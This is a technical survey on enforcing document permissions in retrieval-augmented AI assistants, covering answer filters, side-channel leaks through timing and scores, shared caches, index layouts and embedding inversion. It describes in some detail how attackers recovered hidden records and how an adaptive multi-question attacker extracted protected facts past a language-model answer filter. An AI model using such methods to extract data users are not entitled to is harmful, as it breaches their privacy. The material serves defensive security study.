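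Namboothiri's principle is still sound. Software that fetches forbidden chunks and then discards them must keep them out of its logs, caches and debugging tools as well as the prompt. The search can also expose candidates to the user. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a paper on agents that query company databases, calls for policy checks before the system shows someone a list of possible matches. If the engineer asks about "the Leeds project" and the assistant asks whether that means the office refit or the office closure, the assistant has disclosed the closure before fetching any documents.

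### Filtering the answer

Filtering answers is harder than filtering chunks, because the filter must recognise forbidden information after the model has rephrased it or combined it with something else. If the assistant displays its answer while the model is still writing, the user may also see the first sentences before the filter can block them.

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can make these judgements. The test used 603 spell descriptions from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, each tagged with the character classes that may cast the spell. A wizard asking about a cleric's spell stands for the engineer asking about HR. In ARBITER, a language model checks the question against the user's role before the search and checks the answer afterwards. A separate model checks that the retrieved text supports the answer. The comparison system used a static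 filter, which passes on a document only if one of the document's tags exactly matches the user's class.

The test had 389 questions, of which the system should block 261 and allow 128. The score, F1, is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of blocked questions that deserved it, and the recall R is the share of questions deserving a block that got one. (This is a different recall from the one for searches.) Across four language models, ARBITER scored between 0.83 and 0.89, and the static filter between 0.93 and 0.94.

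F1 makes this gap look small because it weights leaks and needless refusals similarly. With its best model, ARBITER had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.91, while the static filter with the same model had 0.89 and 0.98. They wrongly blocked a similar number of legitimate questions, roughly 35 and 32. But of the 261 questions that should have been blocked, ARBITER let through about 23 and the static filter about five. A company worried about disclosure would therefore have had more than four times as many leaks with ARBITER.

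The comparison probably still favors ARBITER too much. Lorenzo and colleagues attribute the static filter's errors to a similarity threshold that excluded relevant documents and to models that answered from what they had learned about the game in training. Neither is a mistake about permissions. The second error would probably be rarer at the example company, because a model's training data may well include a famous spell but is unlikely to include this year's bonuses.

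When Lorenzo and colleagues used the answer filter alone, it blocked 87% of the cases it should have with Qwen2.5-14B but only 44% with DeepSeek-r1. They chose small models that a company can run on its own machines, and today's larger models would probably do better. ARBITER also lets administrators describe roles in ordinary language, which is convenient when roles change often.

But when the chunks already have reliable labels, comparing two lists takes less computation and gives the same result every time. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that permission decisions should be deterministic and stay outside the language model, while AI can help people write and review the policies. This division of work seems right.

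Liu and colleagues' experiment shows another weakness of answer filters. Their filter removed any run of eight words that matched a protected document, which completely stopped the copying of longer passages. But an automated attacker that could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous response, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model, compared with 60.0% without the filter. It had recovered only 3.3% after the first question, so a test with one question per document would have made the filter look almost perfect. The filter was meant to prevent quotation, and the model was allowed to use many of the documents in its answers, but an access filter that looks for matching words would have the same weakness.

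### Links that lead to forbidden chunks

Some software, including the graph systems that Thornton studied, fetches more chunks after the search by following links. A correct filter on the search does not cover these chunks. Suppose the engineer's search returns a project plan that the engineer is allowed to read, and the plan names a colleague, Dana. The software moves from the plan to Dana's entry in the graph, and from there to every other chunk that mentions Dana, including the HR memo with Dana's bonus. If ten other chunks mention Dana and they are spread evenly across the company, the engineer is allowed to read only two of them.

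Thornton measures the danger as "retrieval pivot risk", which reflects how often this kind of expansion reaches unauthorised records. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the defence as authorisation at each hop, or step from one record to the next. According to Liu and colleagues, the risk fell from 0.95 to zero in tests on three collections once this defence was in place.

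Checking permissions at every hop stops the search from passing through forbidden records to reach permitted ones. A single check after the last hop would also keep the HR memo out of the prompt, but the engineer's results would then depend on documents the engineer can't see. However, checking every hop may miss a useful permitted chunk that the search can reach only through forbidden records.

All these checks rely on correct labels. Liu and colleagues report that defences for graph retrieval remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents' labels were randomly wrong. They also tested the effect of missing labels on a collection of 192 documents, using an ordinary filter before the prompt. The table shows what happened to documents that the filter should have blocked.

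| State of the labels | Forbidden documents that passed the filter | Forbidden documents from which models copied long passages |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0% | 0% |
| Some missing, filter admits unlabelled documents | 12.5% | 9.4–12.5% |
| Some missing, filter rejects unlabelled documents | 0% | 0% |
| Some wrong | 12.5% | 0–12.5% |

Rejecting unlabelled documents modestly lowered scores on ordinary questions. Across the models, these scores ranged from 0.250 to 0.369 with correct labels, and fell to between 0.226 and 0.349. The loss is clearly acceptable for confidential documents. However, rejecting unlabelled documents does not protect against wrong labels, because the filter cannot distinguish them from correct ones.

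### When checking afterwards works well

Post-filtering, if done before the chunks are added to the prompt, suits a company wiki where almost everyone may read almost everything. If a person may read 95% of the relevant pages, the software needs to fetch only 11 chunks to expect ten that the person may read. Pre-filtering would require a long list of permitted pages for each person, or labels on every chunk, and would exclude very little.

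Post-filtering works well with live permissions. OpenFGA describes a design in which the software checks each candidate document before the model sees it, which works when the number of candidates is manageable. The software only has to check a handful of documents, often fewer than the number of chunks retrieved, because several chunks often come from the same document. To be equally up to date, pre-filtering would need a current list of everything the person may read.

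This advantage shrinks quickly as users have access to fewer documents. In the example company, a live check after an unfiltered search has to cover about 50 chunks to return ten permitted results on average, and 60 HR chunks before it reaches the staff FAQ on pay.

Combining the two methods, as Amazon's service does, avoids most of that work. The software can use its copied permissions to narrow the search to the engineer's 2,000 chunks, scan them exactly and fetch 12. If 2% of the copied permissions are out of date and wrongly allow access, checking those 12 against the live permissions removes about one chunk every four searches. The engineer still gets at least ten results almost every time, and the staff FAQ is among them.

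## What a correctly filtered search can still reveal

Suppose the search now filters perfectly, so the engineer never receives a chunk of the HR memo. The query violation rate and the unauthorised chunk rate are both zero. The engineer may still learn something about HR's documents through a side channel, such as response times or relevance scores. According to Liu and colleagues, access-control studies measure whether a system retrieves, routes or answers from restricted documents. Such measurements would not detect a leak through a side channel.

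Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, write post-filtering as P(Q(D)), where the query Q runs on all the data D and the user's policy P then filters the results. The user receives only the filtered results, but the running time and scores can depend on hidden records. Pre-filtering, or Q(P(D)), applies the policy before the search, which prevents this leak only if the scores don't use statistics from the whole collection.

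### Word counts that include hidden files

*A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments* (Büttcher and Clarke, 2005) described the problem for computers that several people share. By its definition, a search result respects a user's permissions only if no aspect of it, including the order of the files, depends on files the user cannot read. Büttcher and Clarke examined desktop search tools from five companies. Only Apple's Spotlight let all users search one common index, and it removed files the user could not read as the last step.

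Keyword search usually gives rare words more weight than common ones. In the formula that Büttcher and Clarke analyse, a word's weight is

w = log(N / n)

where N is the number of files in the index and n is the number that contain the word. If the index covers everyone's files, n counts hidden files too. Suppose the example company uses keyword search, and one chunk that the engineer may read mentions Leeds. If no other chunk does, the word's weight is log(10,000 / 1), or 9.21 with natural logarithms. If HR has one hidden chunk about Leeds, the weight is log(10,000 / 2), or 8.52. In a search for that word, the engineer's readable chunk scores 7.5% lower because of a document that never appears in the results.

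When a word already occurs in 1,000 chunks, adding another chunk that contains it lowers the word's weight by only 0.04%. The signal is therefore strongest for rare words such as project names, which are often the ones worth hiding.

Büttcher and Clarke show that a user who can add files can estimate n from the order of the results, even when the results page hides the scores. For a word in 11,000 files, their method narrows the count to between 10,990 and 11,111. Their search engine filters each word's list of occurrences before ranking starts, so both N and n cover only readable files. On a collection of 528,155 documents, this filtering made searches 54% to 74% slower for a user who could read everything. For a user who could read a tenth of the files, searches were 18% to 36% faster, because the engine had fewer documents to score.

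About a decade later, Wang, Grubbs and colleagues demonstrated the leak on live services in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*. They tested GitHub, the hosted database Orchestrate.io, and Xen.do, which searched a person's email and cloud storage together. On GitHub, they used one of their own accounts as the victim. From another account, they distinguished 50 random words in the victim's document from 50 control words in all 50 runs.

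The signal showed that a word existed somewhere on the service, but not whose files contained it. Five-character words produced false alarms almost every time, because somebody else on GitHub had usually written the same string. For words of nine or more characters, the false-alarm rate was below 0.5%. GitHub's web page still leaked information even though it showed only the order of results, without scores. Orchestrate.io's page did not, apparently because it used an unusual scoring formula.

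Wang and colleagues suggest calculating word weights from public documents only. The weights then reveal nothing about private documents, although they may suit a specialised private collection less well.

### From single words to whole records

These experiments mostly confirmed words that the attacker had already guessed. Espiritu and Cash, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference, show that modern query features can turn the same kind of signal into the recovery of unknown records. (Espiritu works at MongoDB, which sells a competing database.)

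They first studied row-level security in PostgreSQL 18.1, the feature that Kumar recommends for enforcing permissions. PostgreSQL normally applies the permission rule before the user's conditions. But for simple comparisons, such as "equals" or "less than", it may search an index first and check permissions on the matches afterwards, because this is much faster. Each check takes time, so a query that matches only hidden rows takes longer than one that matches nothing, although both return an empty result. Since a comparison can cover a range of values, one response time can rule out many of them at once.

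The test database held a million patient records from 10,000 clinics, and each doctor could read only the records of one clinic. For the text search tests, Espiritu and Cash used the Enron emails, a common research collection. The table shows what they recovered from records that the rules should have hidden.

| System and data | What they recovered | Share found | Share of findings that were correct | Queries | Time |
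|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, 1 million patients | Social security numbers | 99.99% | 99.99% | 40 million | 2.5 hours |
| PostgreSQL, sample of 100,000 patients | Which number, ZIP code and age belong together | 100% | 100% | 14 million | About 1.3 hours |
| Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, 1,000 emails | All indexed words and sequences of two to four words | 100% | 100% | 32 million | 6 hours |

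The first row averages about 40 queries per social security number. The second row starts from values already recovered, so its time does not include finding them.

The strength of the timing signal depended on how the permission rule was written. When the rule looked up the doctor's clinic in another table, a single timing test was right almost every time on a quiet server and 96% of the time with the processor 95% busy. When the rule read the clinic from a session setting, much as in Kumar's design, a single test was right 73% of the time on a quiet server and 50% of the time on the busy server, which is no better than guessing. Encrypting the disk made no difference, because the database works on decrypted data in memory.

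Elasticsearch and OpenSearch are closely related text search engines with a feature called document-level security, which hides documents from users who lack permission. Espiritu and Cash used scores rather than timing on these engines, because in early experiments they could not get a timing signal as reliable as PostgreSQL's. The engines' autocomplete feature scores a partly typed word using the indexed words that could complete it, including words that occur only in hidden documents. An attacker can therefore build up an unknown word from its beginning instead of guessing it whole.

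Espiritu and Cash then joined overlapping four-word sequences into longer passages. In a test with ten emails, the result had gaps and did not reliably show where one email ended and another began, but a reader could still follow its meaning.

The attacker in these experiments was a legitimate user who could send a wide range of queries directly to the database. The PostgreSQL data fitted in memory, which kept the timings steady. In the text search tests, the attacker could add documents and see scores, and nobody else changed the index during the attack. Recovering word sequences also required an optional search-as-you-type index. The paper calls the text search results a best case, and rate limits or heavy traffic would make either attack harder.

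### How limited the leak is

The vendors disclose these leaks. Elastic's *Security limitations* states that searches never return restricted documents, but that scores do not account for the user's restrictions. A user could therefore learn which words occur only in hidden documents and how many hidden documents contain a given word. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* warns that running times may reveal the amount of unseen data or something about its distribution. It adds that if such leaks are a concern, it is "probably unwise to grant any access to the data at all".

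According to a message on PostgreSQL's developer mailing list, a related leak through unique keys is minor because an attacker must already know the hidden value or try every possible one. Espiritu and Cash reply that this no longer holds when users can search by range or prefix and combine conditions. Trying every possible social security number would have taken two billion queries and about 70 hours by their estimate, compared with 40 million queries and 2.5 hours for their method. They conclude that filtering after the query is "inherently brittle" in databases with such features.

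They informed all three projects in January 2026. Elastic said it considered the problem a low priority, and PostgreSQL and OpenSearch sent basic acknowledgements.

The vendors' warnings are accurate, but a builder who reads that users might infer "the amount of unseen data" is unlikely to expect them to recover a million social security numbers. The danger for a RAG assistant depends on what users can send to the database. Espiritu and Cash leave open whether their attacks work through an application that offers only a fixed set of searches, as many assistants do. The conditions they tested are much closer to those of analysts, notebooks and AI agents that write their own database queries.

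Their repair for PostgreSQL puts the clinic first in each index and rewrites the permission rule so that the database can use that index. A search then reads only rows from the doctor's own clinic. With both changes, the timing test was 49% to 53% accurate, which is about as good as guessing. Neither change worked alone. The repair suits tables in which each row belongs to one tenant or department. It is harder to apply to a chunk that several groups may read, because the chunk has no single owner to put first in the index.

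One suggested fix for text search engines is to complete partial words only from documents the user may read. Another is to leave the completions out of the score. A separate index for each tenant prevents the leak completely but costs more to run.

### What carries over to embeddings

No one appears to have published measurements of timing leaks in a permission-filtered vector database, and Espiritu and Cash did not test vector search. Part of their result probably still applies, because vector databases also store ordinary metadata. If a PostgreSQL table holds document titles and dates beside the embeddings, its indexes on those columns work the same way as the ones in the study.

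The leak through word counts does not affect a plain similarity score. The calculation uses only the engineer's question and the staff FAQ on pay, so the FAQ scores 0.80 whether or not the HR memo exists, and showing the engineer this score reveals nothing about the memo.

A filtered search can still reveal that a hidden document exists if the software adjusts scores before filtering. Suppose it divides every score by the highest one it found. An FAQ that scores 0.80 gets 1.00 if it is the best match in the index, but 0.83 (0.80 / 0.96) if a restricted HR memo scores 0.96. An engineer who sees a top result with a score of 0.83 can tell that the filter removed something.

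*Entity-Collision* (2026) reports a real leak of this kind in a memory system for AI agents. The system ran a keyword search and a vector search over all agents' memories, combined the two rankings and then removed other agents' memories from the results. An agent received only its own memories, but their scores and order depended on what other agents had stored.

The system combined the rankings with reciprocal rank fusion, which in a common version adds 1 / (60 + rank) from each list. Suppose that, among the chunks the engineer may read, the staff FAQ ranks first by keywords and third by similarity, and the holiday policy ranks second by keywords and first by similarity. The FAQ scores 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.0323 and the policy scores 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325, so the policy comes first. HR then adds three chunks that fall between them in the keyword ranking. The policy drops to fifth in that list,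 its total falls to 1/65 + 1/61 = 0.0318, and the FAQ now comes first. The engineer sees the two results change places even though neither document has changed.

The developers fixed this by removing other agents' memories before combining the rankings, then renumbering what was left. In three keyword tests after the fix, an agent's results had the same scores and order whether or not the store held another agent's memories.

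The number of results can also reveal that hidden chunks exist. If the software fetches ten chunks and removes eight, an engineer who sees two results can infer that hidden chunks took the other places. The engineer gets two on average anyway, so a single short list reveals little about the hidden documents. It is also weaker evidence than a keyword match, which proves that a hidden document contains the word, because a vector search returns the nearest chunks even when none is really about the subject.

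If the software instead keeps fetching until it has ten permitted chunks, the number of results stays the same but the search time may vary. A question about bonuses, for example, needs more fetching than one about engineering. An exact scan of only the 2,000 permitted chunks avoids both signals because it skips HR's chunks.

Such a timing difference would be hard to detect through an assistant, because the language model takes far longer than the search. A program that calls the search service directly would get a much clearer signal. Search behaviour can leak information even when the embeddings are encrypted, as *More Than You Expect!* (2026) shows with its attacks on encrypted vector search.

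### Answers saved from someone else's question

An answer cache can bypass a correct filter. To save time and money, some RAG systems store their answers and reuse them when a similar question arrives. Suppose an HR employee asks about this year's bonuses, and the assistant stores an answer that includes the amounts. If the cache compares only the questions, the engineer who asks next receives HR's answer. The software doesn't run a search, so it never applies the filter that would have removed the HR memo.

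*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026), a study of how attackers can make such caches return wrong answers, describes shared caching as common in systems with several tenants. Newer designs check more than the question, but not necessarily who is asking. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reuses an answer only if the questions are similar, the retrieved chunks overlap enough, the document versions match and the current chunks support the answer.

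If the engineer's chunks came from a fresh, filtered search, these tests would probably reject an answer containing HR's bonus amounts. But the published algorithm first looks for saved search results, again without checking who the user is. It could therefore load HR's chunks for the engineer, and HR's answer would then pass every test. *FinCacheServe* (2026), a cache for financial documents, also checks evidence and source versions, but does not list the reader's permissions among its conditions for reuse.

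*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in systems that connect language models to tools, recommends that every request carry a token identifying the tenant and that every component, including the cache, check it. This keeps customers apart but does not separate departments of the same customer, such as HR and engineering, because they share a tenant.

Inside a company, a cached answer, like a summary of several documents, must go only to people who may read every source. The cache must store the sources' IDs with each answer and check current permissions whenever it reuses one. A separate cache for each department is simpler, but its permissions can still become outdated, and the model has to answer the same question about a company-wide document up to nine times, once per department.

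A cache that checks permissions can still leak information through its response times. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that caching systems respond faster to questions that resemble earlier ones. An engineer who gets an unusually quick answer about redundancy pay may conclude that a colleague has asked about it.

Language model servers also cache the processed beginnings of prompts. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) could almost always tell from one test whether another tenant had recently sent a particular text, provided the text was at least 256 tokens (word fragments) long and the server was running at no more than half its capacity. Delaying the response to the cached request does not hide this, because the requests queued behind it still finish sooner.

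With this method, an attacker can confirm a text they already have much more easily than they can discover an unknown one. Commercial providers keep the caches of different customers or accounts separate, but this does not help if a company's assistant serves all employees through one account. Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for groups whose data must stay apart. In the example company, the assistant would have to include the user's department in each request to the model server.

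## Arranging the index for many roles and tenants

A company that keeps separate caches for HR and engineering could also give each department its own index, so that no forbidden chunks slow an engineer's search. But each index needs its own copy of the company-wide chunks, so the nine indexes together store 18,000 vectors for 10,000 chunks.

Han and colleagues measure this trade-off with two ratios. Storage amplification is the number of vectors stored across all indexes divided by the number in the dataset. Query amplification is the average work a query takes divided by the work it would take on an index that holds only the vectors the reader may see. Separate indexes for each department have a storage amplification of 1.8 and a query amplification of 1. A single shared index stores each vector once, but its inflation factor of 5 makes queries slower.

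To estimate how much slower, Han and colleagues fitted a formula to search times on their own machine:

cost = 0.0821 log₂ n + 0.1159 c + 2.3110

Here n is the number of vectors in the index and c is the length of the search's candidate queue. Queue length matters far more than index size, and an inflation factor of 5 requires a queue five times as long.

The formula matters only for large collections. Below about 3,000 vectors, scanning every vector is faster than searching a graph, so the example company could scan the 2,000 chunks that an engineer is allowed to read. The table therefore assumes a company a thousand times larger, with ten million chunks in the same proportions and a normal queue length of 100.

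| Layout | Storage amplification | Inflation factor | Estimated query amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared index | 1.0 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Three indexes, each serving three departments | 1.2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| One index per department and one for company-wide chunks | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| One index per department, with company-wide chunks copied into each | 1.8 | 1 | 1.0 |

Keeping the company-wide chunks in their own index avoids storing any chunk twice, but every search has to query two indexes. This works well here because each chunk belongs either to one department or to everyone.

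Permissions usually overlap more than this. *HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) simulated companies with 1,000 users and 100 roles. One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times the memory of a shared index. One index for each combination of roles that users held took up to 408 times the memory but was only slightly faster than one per role.

### Where the graph search loses time or results

HNSW builds its graph by adding embeddings one at a time. The software picks each embedding's highest layer at random and links it to a limited number of similar embeddings, such as 16, in that layer and every layer below.

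In the bottom layer, the search keeps a list of embeddings still to explore and a list of the best results so far. It repeatedly takes the unexplored embedding closest to the question and compares the question with that embedding's neighbours. It stops when the results list is full and the closest unexplored embedding is farther from the question than the worst result.

*SIEVE* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a permission filter can act on either list. The hnswlib library filters only the results. This barely reduces recall, but only about one in five explored chunks passes the engineer's permission filter, so the search takes about five times as long.

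If the software filters neighbours instead, the search avoids this delay but can run out of usable links. Search is hardest for readers who can access too few chunks for an efficient graph search but too many for a quick scan. Li and colleagues call this range the "unhappy middle".

### Adding links to a single graph

Filtered-DiskANN uses labels, such as department names, when it builds the graph. Han and colleagues describe two versions. The first adds embeddings one at a time and uses both similarity and shared labels to decide which links to keep. The second builds a graph for each label, merges these graphs, and then removes links from embeddings that have too many.

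Either way, the engineer's search gets better routes through engineering's chunks, and the index stores each vector only once. But the software needs the labels when it builds the graph, and Li and colleagues put the limit for such graphs at fewer than 200 distinct labels. A reader with several roles also needs routes between chunks with different labels. Filtered-DiskANN cannot join the separate routes during a search, so it must examine extra candidates for that reader.

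ACORN works with filters that aren't known in advance. It follows only links to permitted chunks and makes up for the lost links by checking more neighbours. One version, ACORN-γ, stores γ times as many neighbours for each embedding. The other, ACORN-1, stores a nearly ordinary graph and checks neighbours of neighbours during the search.

In the tests reported in *ACORN* (2024), ACORN-γ answered 2 to 1,000 times as many queries per second as earlier methods at a recall of 0.9. ACORN-1 was up to five times slower than ACORN-γ, but ACORN-γ's index took 9 to 53 times as long to build.

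The reader with the narrowest access determines how large γ should be. If everyone may read at least 20% of the chunks, γ can be 5, which raises the number of links per chunk from 16 to 80. A contractor who may read only 20 of 10,000 chunks would raise γ to 500 and the number of links per chunk to 8,000. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, γ would have reached 23,810. They set it to 12 instead and used a plain scan for roles that could read less than a twelfth of the data.

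### Choosing which indexes to build

SIEVE builds several indexes and picks one for each query. Its candidates are indexes over the vectors that match each filter used in past queries. It estimates how much search time each candidate would save and repeatedly adds the one with the largest saving per unit of memory until it reaches a memory limit. It always keeps an index of the whole dataset as a fallback.

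For each query, SIEVE finds the smallest index that covers everything the filter allows, or uses a plain scan if it estimates that a scan would be faster. One index can serve several filters. In the example company, a combined HR and finance index would hold 3,000 chunks. An HR employee may read 2,000 of them, so the index would also serve HR fairly well. Li and colleagues report searches up to 8.06 times as fast as with existing indexes, using less than 2.15 times the memory of a standard HNSW graph.

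SIEVE relies on past queries, which suits permissions less well than, say, the filters in an online shop. A department that searches frequently gets a fast index, while one that rarely searches may have to use the fallback. This makes some people's searches slower, but it doesn't give them access to more documents.

HoneyBee organizes its indexes around roles instead. Zhong and colleagues point out that companies have far fewer roles than users, and that roles change less often than the people who hold them. When an employee moves from HR to engineering, HoneyBee only changes which indexes it searches for that employee.

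The algorithm begins with one index for all roles. It then takes the largest index that serves more than one role and moves roles out of it into a new index, one at a time. At each step it chooses the role whose move should save the most search time per unit of added memory. It copies any documents that belong in both indexes, and stops when it reaches the memory limit or finds no useful move.

In the example company, moving HR out creates a new index of 2,000 chunks and leaves 9,000 in the old one. The total is 11,000 because both indexes now hold the company-wide chunks. Moving finance into the new index as well changes the sizes to 3,000 and 8,000, and the total stays the same.

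Zhong and colleagues compared HoneyBee with a shared index under PostgreSQL's row-level security. In a simulated company with a hierarchy and one role per user, HoneyBee was six times as fast when retrieving ten results and used 1.4 times the memory. When retrieving 100 results, it was 13.5 times as fast and used 1.24 times the memory. When they assigned permissions at random, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the memory. HoneyBee therefore works best in an organisation where the same people tend to share the same documents.

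### Copying and merging in Veda

HoneyBee's splitting method keeps all of a role's documents in one index. Han and colleagues' Veda uses smaller units called exclusive blocks, each containing the chunks that exactly the same set of roles may read. The example company has ten blocks, one for each department and one for company-wide chunks.

Veda first looks for useful copies. It can copy one block into another only if everyone who can read the destination can also read the copied chunks. It can copy the company-wide chunks into HR's block, but not the reverse. After the copy, HR's block holds 2,000 chunks, and an HR search needs one index instead of two. The company-wide block stays in place for the other departments, so total storage rises to 11,000 vectors.

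Veda estimates how much search time each possible copy would save per added vector. It makes the copy with the highest estimate, recalculates the estimates and repeats until it runs out of storage or no copy helps.

Next, Veda checks which blocks to merge. A merge replaces two blocks with one combined block, so it needs no extra storage, but it can mix permitted and forbidden chunks. If Veda merged HR's original block with the company-wide block, HR would again need only one index, but an engineer looking for company-wide chunks would have to search HR's chunks too, with an inflation factor of 2. Veda merges blocks only when the estimated average search time falls.

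Finally, Veda builds an HNSW index for each large group and uses plain scans for small blocks. If a role may read only a small part of a large group, Veda can store that part separately, provided there is storage left.

For each role, Veda keeps a list of groups that together contain everything the role may read. A search starts with the groups that hold no forbidden chunks and keeps the ten best results. It then makes a short search of each mixed group. Suppose the tenth result so far has a similarity of 0.75, and the tenth candidate in the mixed group, counting forbidden chunks, has 0.70. Nothing further down in that group should improve the results, so Veda can stop searching it. If the candidate's similarity were higher than the result's, Veda would continue searching the group with a longer queue.

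On a dataset of a million vectors, this let Veda skip the longer search in at least 68% of its visits to mixed groups. But forbidden chunks affect when the search stops, so its running time could leak information about them.

EffVeda, a faster version of Veda, avoids recalculating every option after each change. It planned the layout for the million vectors in 2 to 4 seconds, depending on the storage limit. Veda took 77 seconds to 22 minutes, and HoneyBee took about 3 minutes to 2.5 hours.

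### How much faster Veda is

Han and colleagues tested three datasets with permissions generated from OrgAccess, a benchmark of access rules in organisations. They limited storage amplification to 1.1 and averaged the speeds over six queue lengths.

| Dataset | Vectors | Roles | Storage amplification with one index per role | Veda's speed relative to SIEVE | Veda's speed relative to HoneyBee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
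| SIFT-1M, images | 1,000,000 | 82 | 11.4 | 2.24 times | 13.17 times |
| PAPER, text | 2,029,997 | 87 | 5.3 | 5.60 times | 42.61 times |
| AMZN, book reviews | 212,404 | 64 | 15.1 | 2.61 times | 8.69 times |

EffVeda was 2.22 to 4.19 times as fast as SIEVE and 8.46 to 32.59 times as fast as HoneyBee.

With a queue length of 100 on the book reviews, Veda answered about 3,160 queries per second. One index per role answered about 3,050 and used almost 14 times the storage. On the images, Veda answered about 2,020 queries per second, compared with 5,770 for one index per role and 24 for a single shared index.

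HoneyBee answered 163 queries per second on the images, about seven times as many as the shared index. This is close to the sixfold gain that Zhong and colleagues reported, so a faulty HoneyBee set-up is unlikely to explain Veda's lead. The tight storage limit explains some of it. Veda's advantage is largest when there is little extra storage, so a company with plenty of memory should expect a smaller gap.

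Most of these tests used questions drawn from data that the role could read, like an engineer's question about engineering. A separate test on the images also used questions from outside that data, like the engineer's question about bonuses. Veda, EffVeda and SIEVE kept a recall of at least 0.99 throughout, and ACORN-γ stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. HoneyBee and the shared index fell to between 0.90 and 0.93 on the outside questions.

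ACORN-1 was often faster than Veda in the speed tests, but its recall was below 0.40 throughout. A team that compared only queries per second could easily choose ACORN-1 and miss more than half of the results the search should return.

### When one shared index is enough

If someone may read nearly everything, a shared index contains few forbidden chunks, so splitting it only adds searches. For people with several roles, Han and colleagues therefore kept an extra index of the whole dataset and used it whenever a query could reach more than 80% of the vectors. This raised storage amplification to 2.1. They chose the 80% threshold without measuring the break-even point.

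Veda's lead also shrank in this test. With a queue length of 100 and every combination of roles equally likely, Veda answered about 2,065 queries per second and SIEVE about 1,984, a difference of 4%.

A shared index can be good enough even when users can read well below 80% of the documents. In one of Zhong and colleagues' simulated companies, users had up to nine roles and could read 28.5% of the documents on average. A shared index was about as fast as one index per role, which used seven times as much memory and often required searching several indexes for one question.

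Veda and HoneyBee also depend on a manageable number of fairly stable roles. Nine departments could form 511 combinations, although the example company uses only ten. In Han and colleagues' datasets, 64 to 87 roles produced 641 to 757 combinations. A company where people constantly share single files with named colleagues would have many more combinations, most covering only a few chunks. An assistant that answers several people at once may need others.

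### Updating several copies

Storing copies of a chunk in several indexes makes updates more work. With one index for each of nine departments, adding or deleting a company-wide chunk means changing all nine indexes.

Revoking a role's access to a chunk moves the chunk to a different exclusive block. If the company withdraws a company-wide chunk from HR only, Veda must remove it from HR's copy and put it in a new block for the other eight departments. HNSW usually marks a removed vector as deleted and leaves it in the graph. Han and colleagues outline these steps and suggest replanning only the affected groups, but they list frequent additions and revocations as future work.

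Zhong and colleagues tested changes to roles in HoneyBee. After fewer than five additions, searches on updated indexes were about as fast as on rebuilt ones. After more additions, searches were slower on updated indexes than on rebuilt ones. Deleting roles caused no such slowdown. They leave open how a system should decide when a rebuild is worthwhile.

### If somebody forgets the filter

In a shared index, a query without a permission filter searches all 10,000 chunks, including 8,000 that the engineer isn't allowed to read. Grouping the departments in threes reduces the search to 4,000 chunks, of which 2,000 are forbidden. This more than halves the estimated computation per search but barely improves isolation. If permission is unrelated to relevance, 99.9% of unfiltered ten-result searches would still return at least one forbidden chunk. The same risk exists in any group where Veda has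 merged chunks with different permitted readers.

An engineer who searches an index that holds only engineering and company-wide chunks can't retrieve anything forbidden. The choice of index then becomes the permission check. If the software sends the engineer's question to HR's index by mistake, it exposes all 1,000 of HR's chunks. Trusted code should therefore choose the index based on the user's verified identity, and neither the user nor the language model should be able to specify it.

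Tenants are easier to separate than departments. If nine customer firms share no documents, nine indexes store nothing twice, and each has an inflation factor of 1. Many vector databases offer named compartments for this, which vendors call namespaces, collections or partitions. Zilliz, which develops the vector database Milvus, says in *Building Secure RAG Workflows with Chunk-Level Data Partitioning* that storing each customer's data separately in Milvus makes it inaccessible to other tenants. Zilliz says the rights of individual users within a tenant are harder to enforce because companies use so many kinds of access rules. Yalamarthi and Pappachan likewise find that current vector databases do not fully support such detailed permissions.

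How much a compartment protects depends on what separates it from the others. Zhong and colleagues list three common designs.

| Design | What a forgotten tenant filter exposes | What else could expose another tenant |
|---|---|---|
| A database for each tenant | Nothing from other tenants | Connecting to the wrong database |
| Separate tables in one database | Nothing from other tenants | Naming the wrong table, if the account can read it |
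| Shared tables with a tenant column | Every tenant's chunks | A wrong tenant value in the filter |

Separate credentials for each tenant make the first two designs more secure, because the database can then reject requests for another tenant's data. Without them, a single application bug could still expose that data.

Separate indexes can be expensive to run when there are thousands of small tenants. Curator, a system from Zhong and colleagues, keeps all tenants' vectors in one tree, grouped by similarity, and records which branches each tenant can use. A search can skip the other branches, which avoids most of the wasted work. However, isolation again depends on those records and the code that checks them.

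For most services with several customers, a separate compartment for each tenant with a permission filter inside it is sensible. The filter is worth keeping even on an index that should contain only permitted chunks. Veda's design skips it there to save time, so if a revocation fails to remove one copy of a chunk, the search will keep returning that chunk. Checking ten results against a current list of permissions would catch the error and take very little time.

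## Recovering text from stored embeddings

Permission filters don't protect against someone who copies the vector database instead of searching it. If the company keeps the text elsewhere and the copy holds only 10,000 embeddings, an HR memo appears in the copy as a few lists of numbers.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) notes that people often assume embeddings are safe to expose because a human reader can't interpret the numbers. Experiments since 2020 have steadily weakened that assumption. Embedding inversion can recover many short texts word for word, and when it can't, it often still recovers names or the text's subject.

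### Why the words survive

Developers train encoders to capture meaning rather than to store wording, but meaning depends on details. A useful search has to separate a memo about this year's bonuses from one about last year's, so the two memos need different embeddings, and that difference carries information about the words.

An embedding also has plenty of room for a short text. GTR-base, an openly available encoder that appears in most of these studies, produces 768 numbers, which take up 24,576 bits at 32 bits each. A text of 32 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, needs at most 32 × log₂ 32,000, or about 480 bits. The embedding has about 50 times that space, though this doesn't prove that the encoder keeps the wording.

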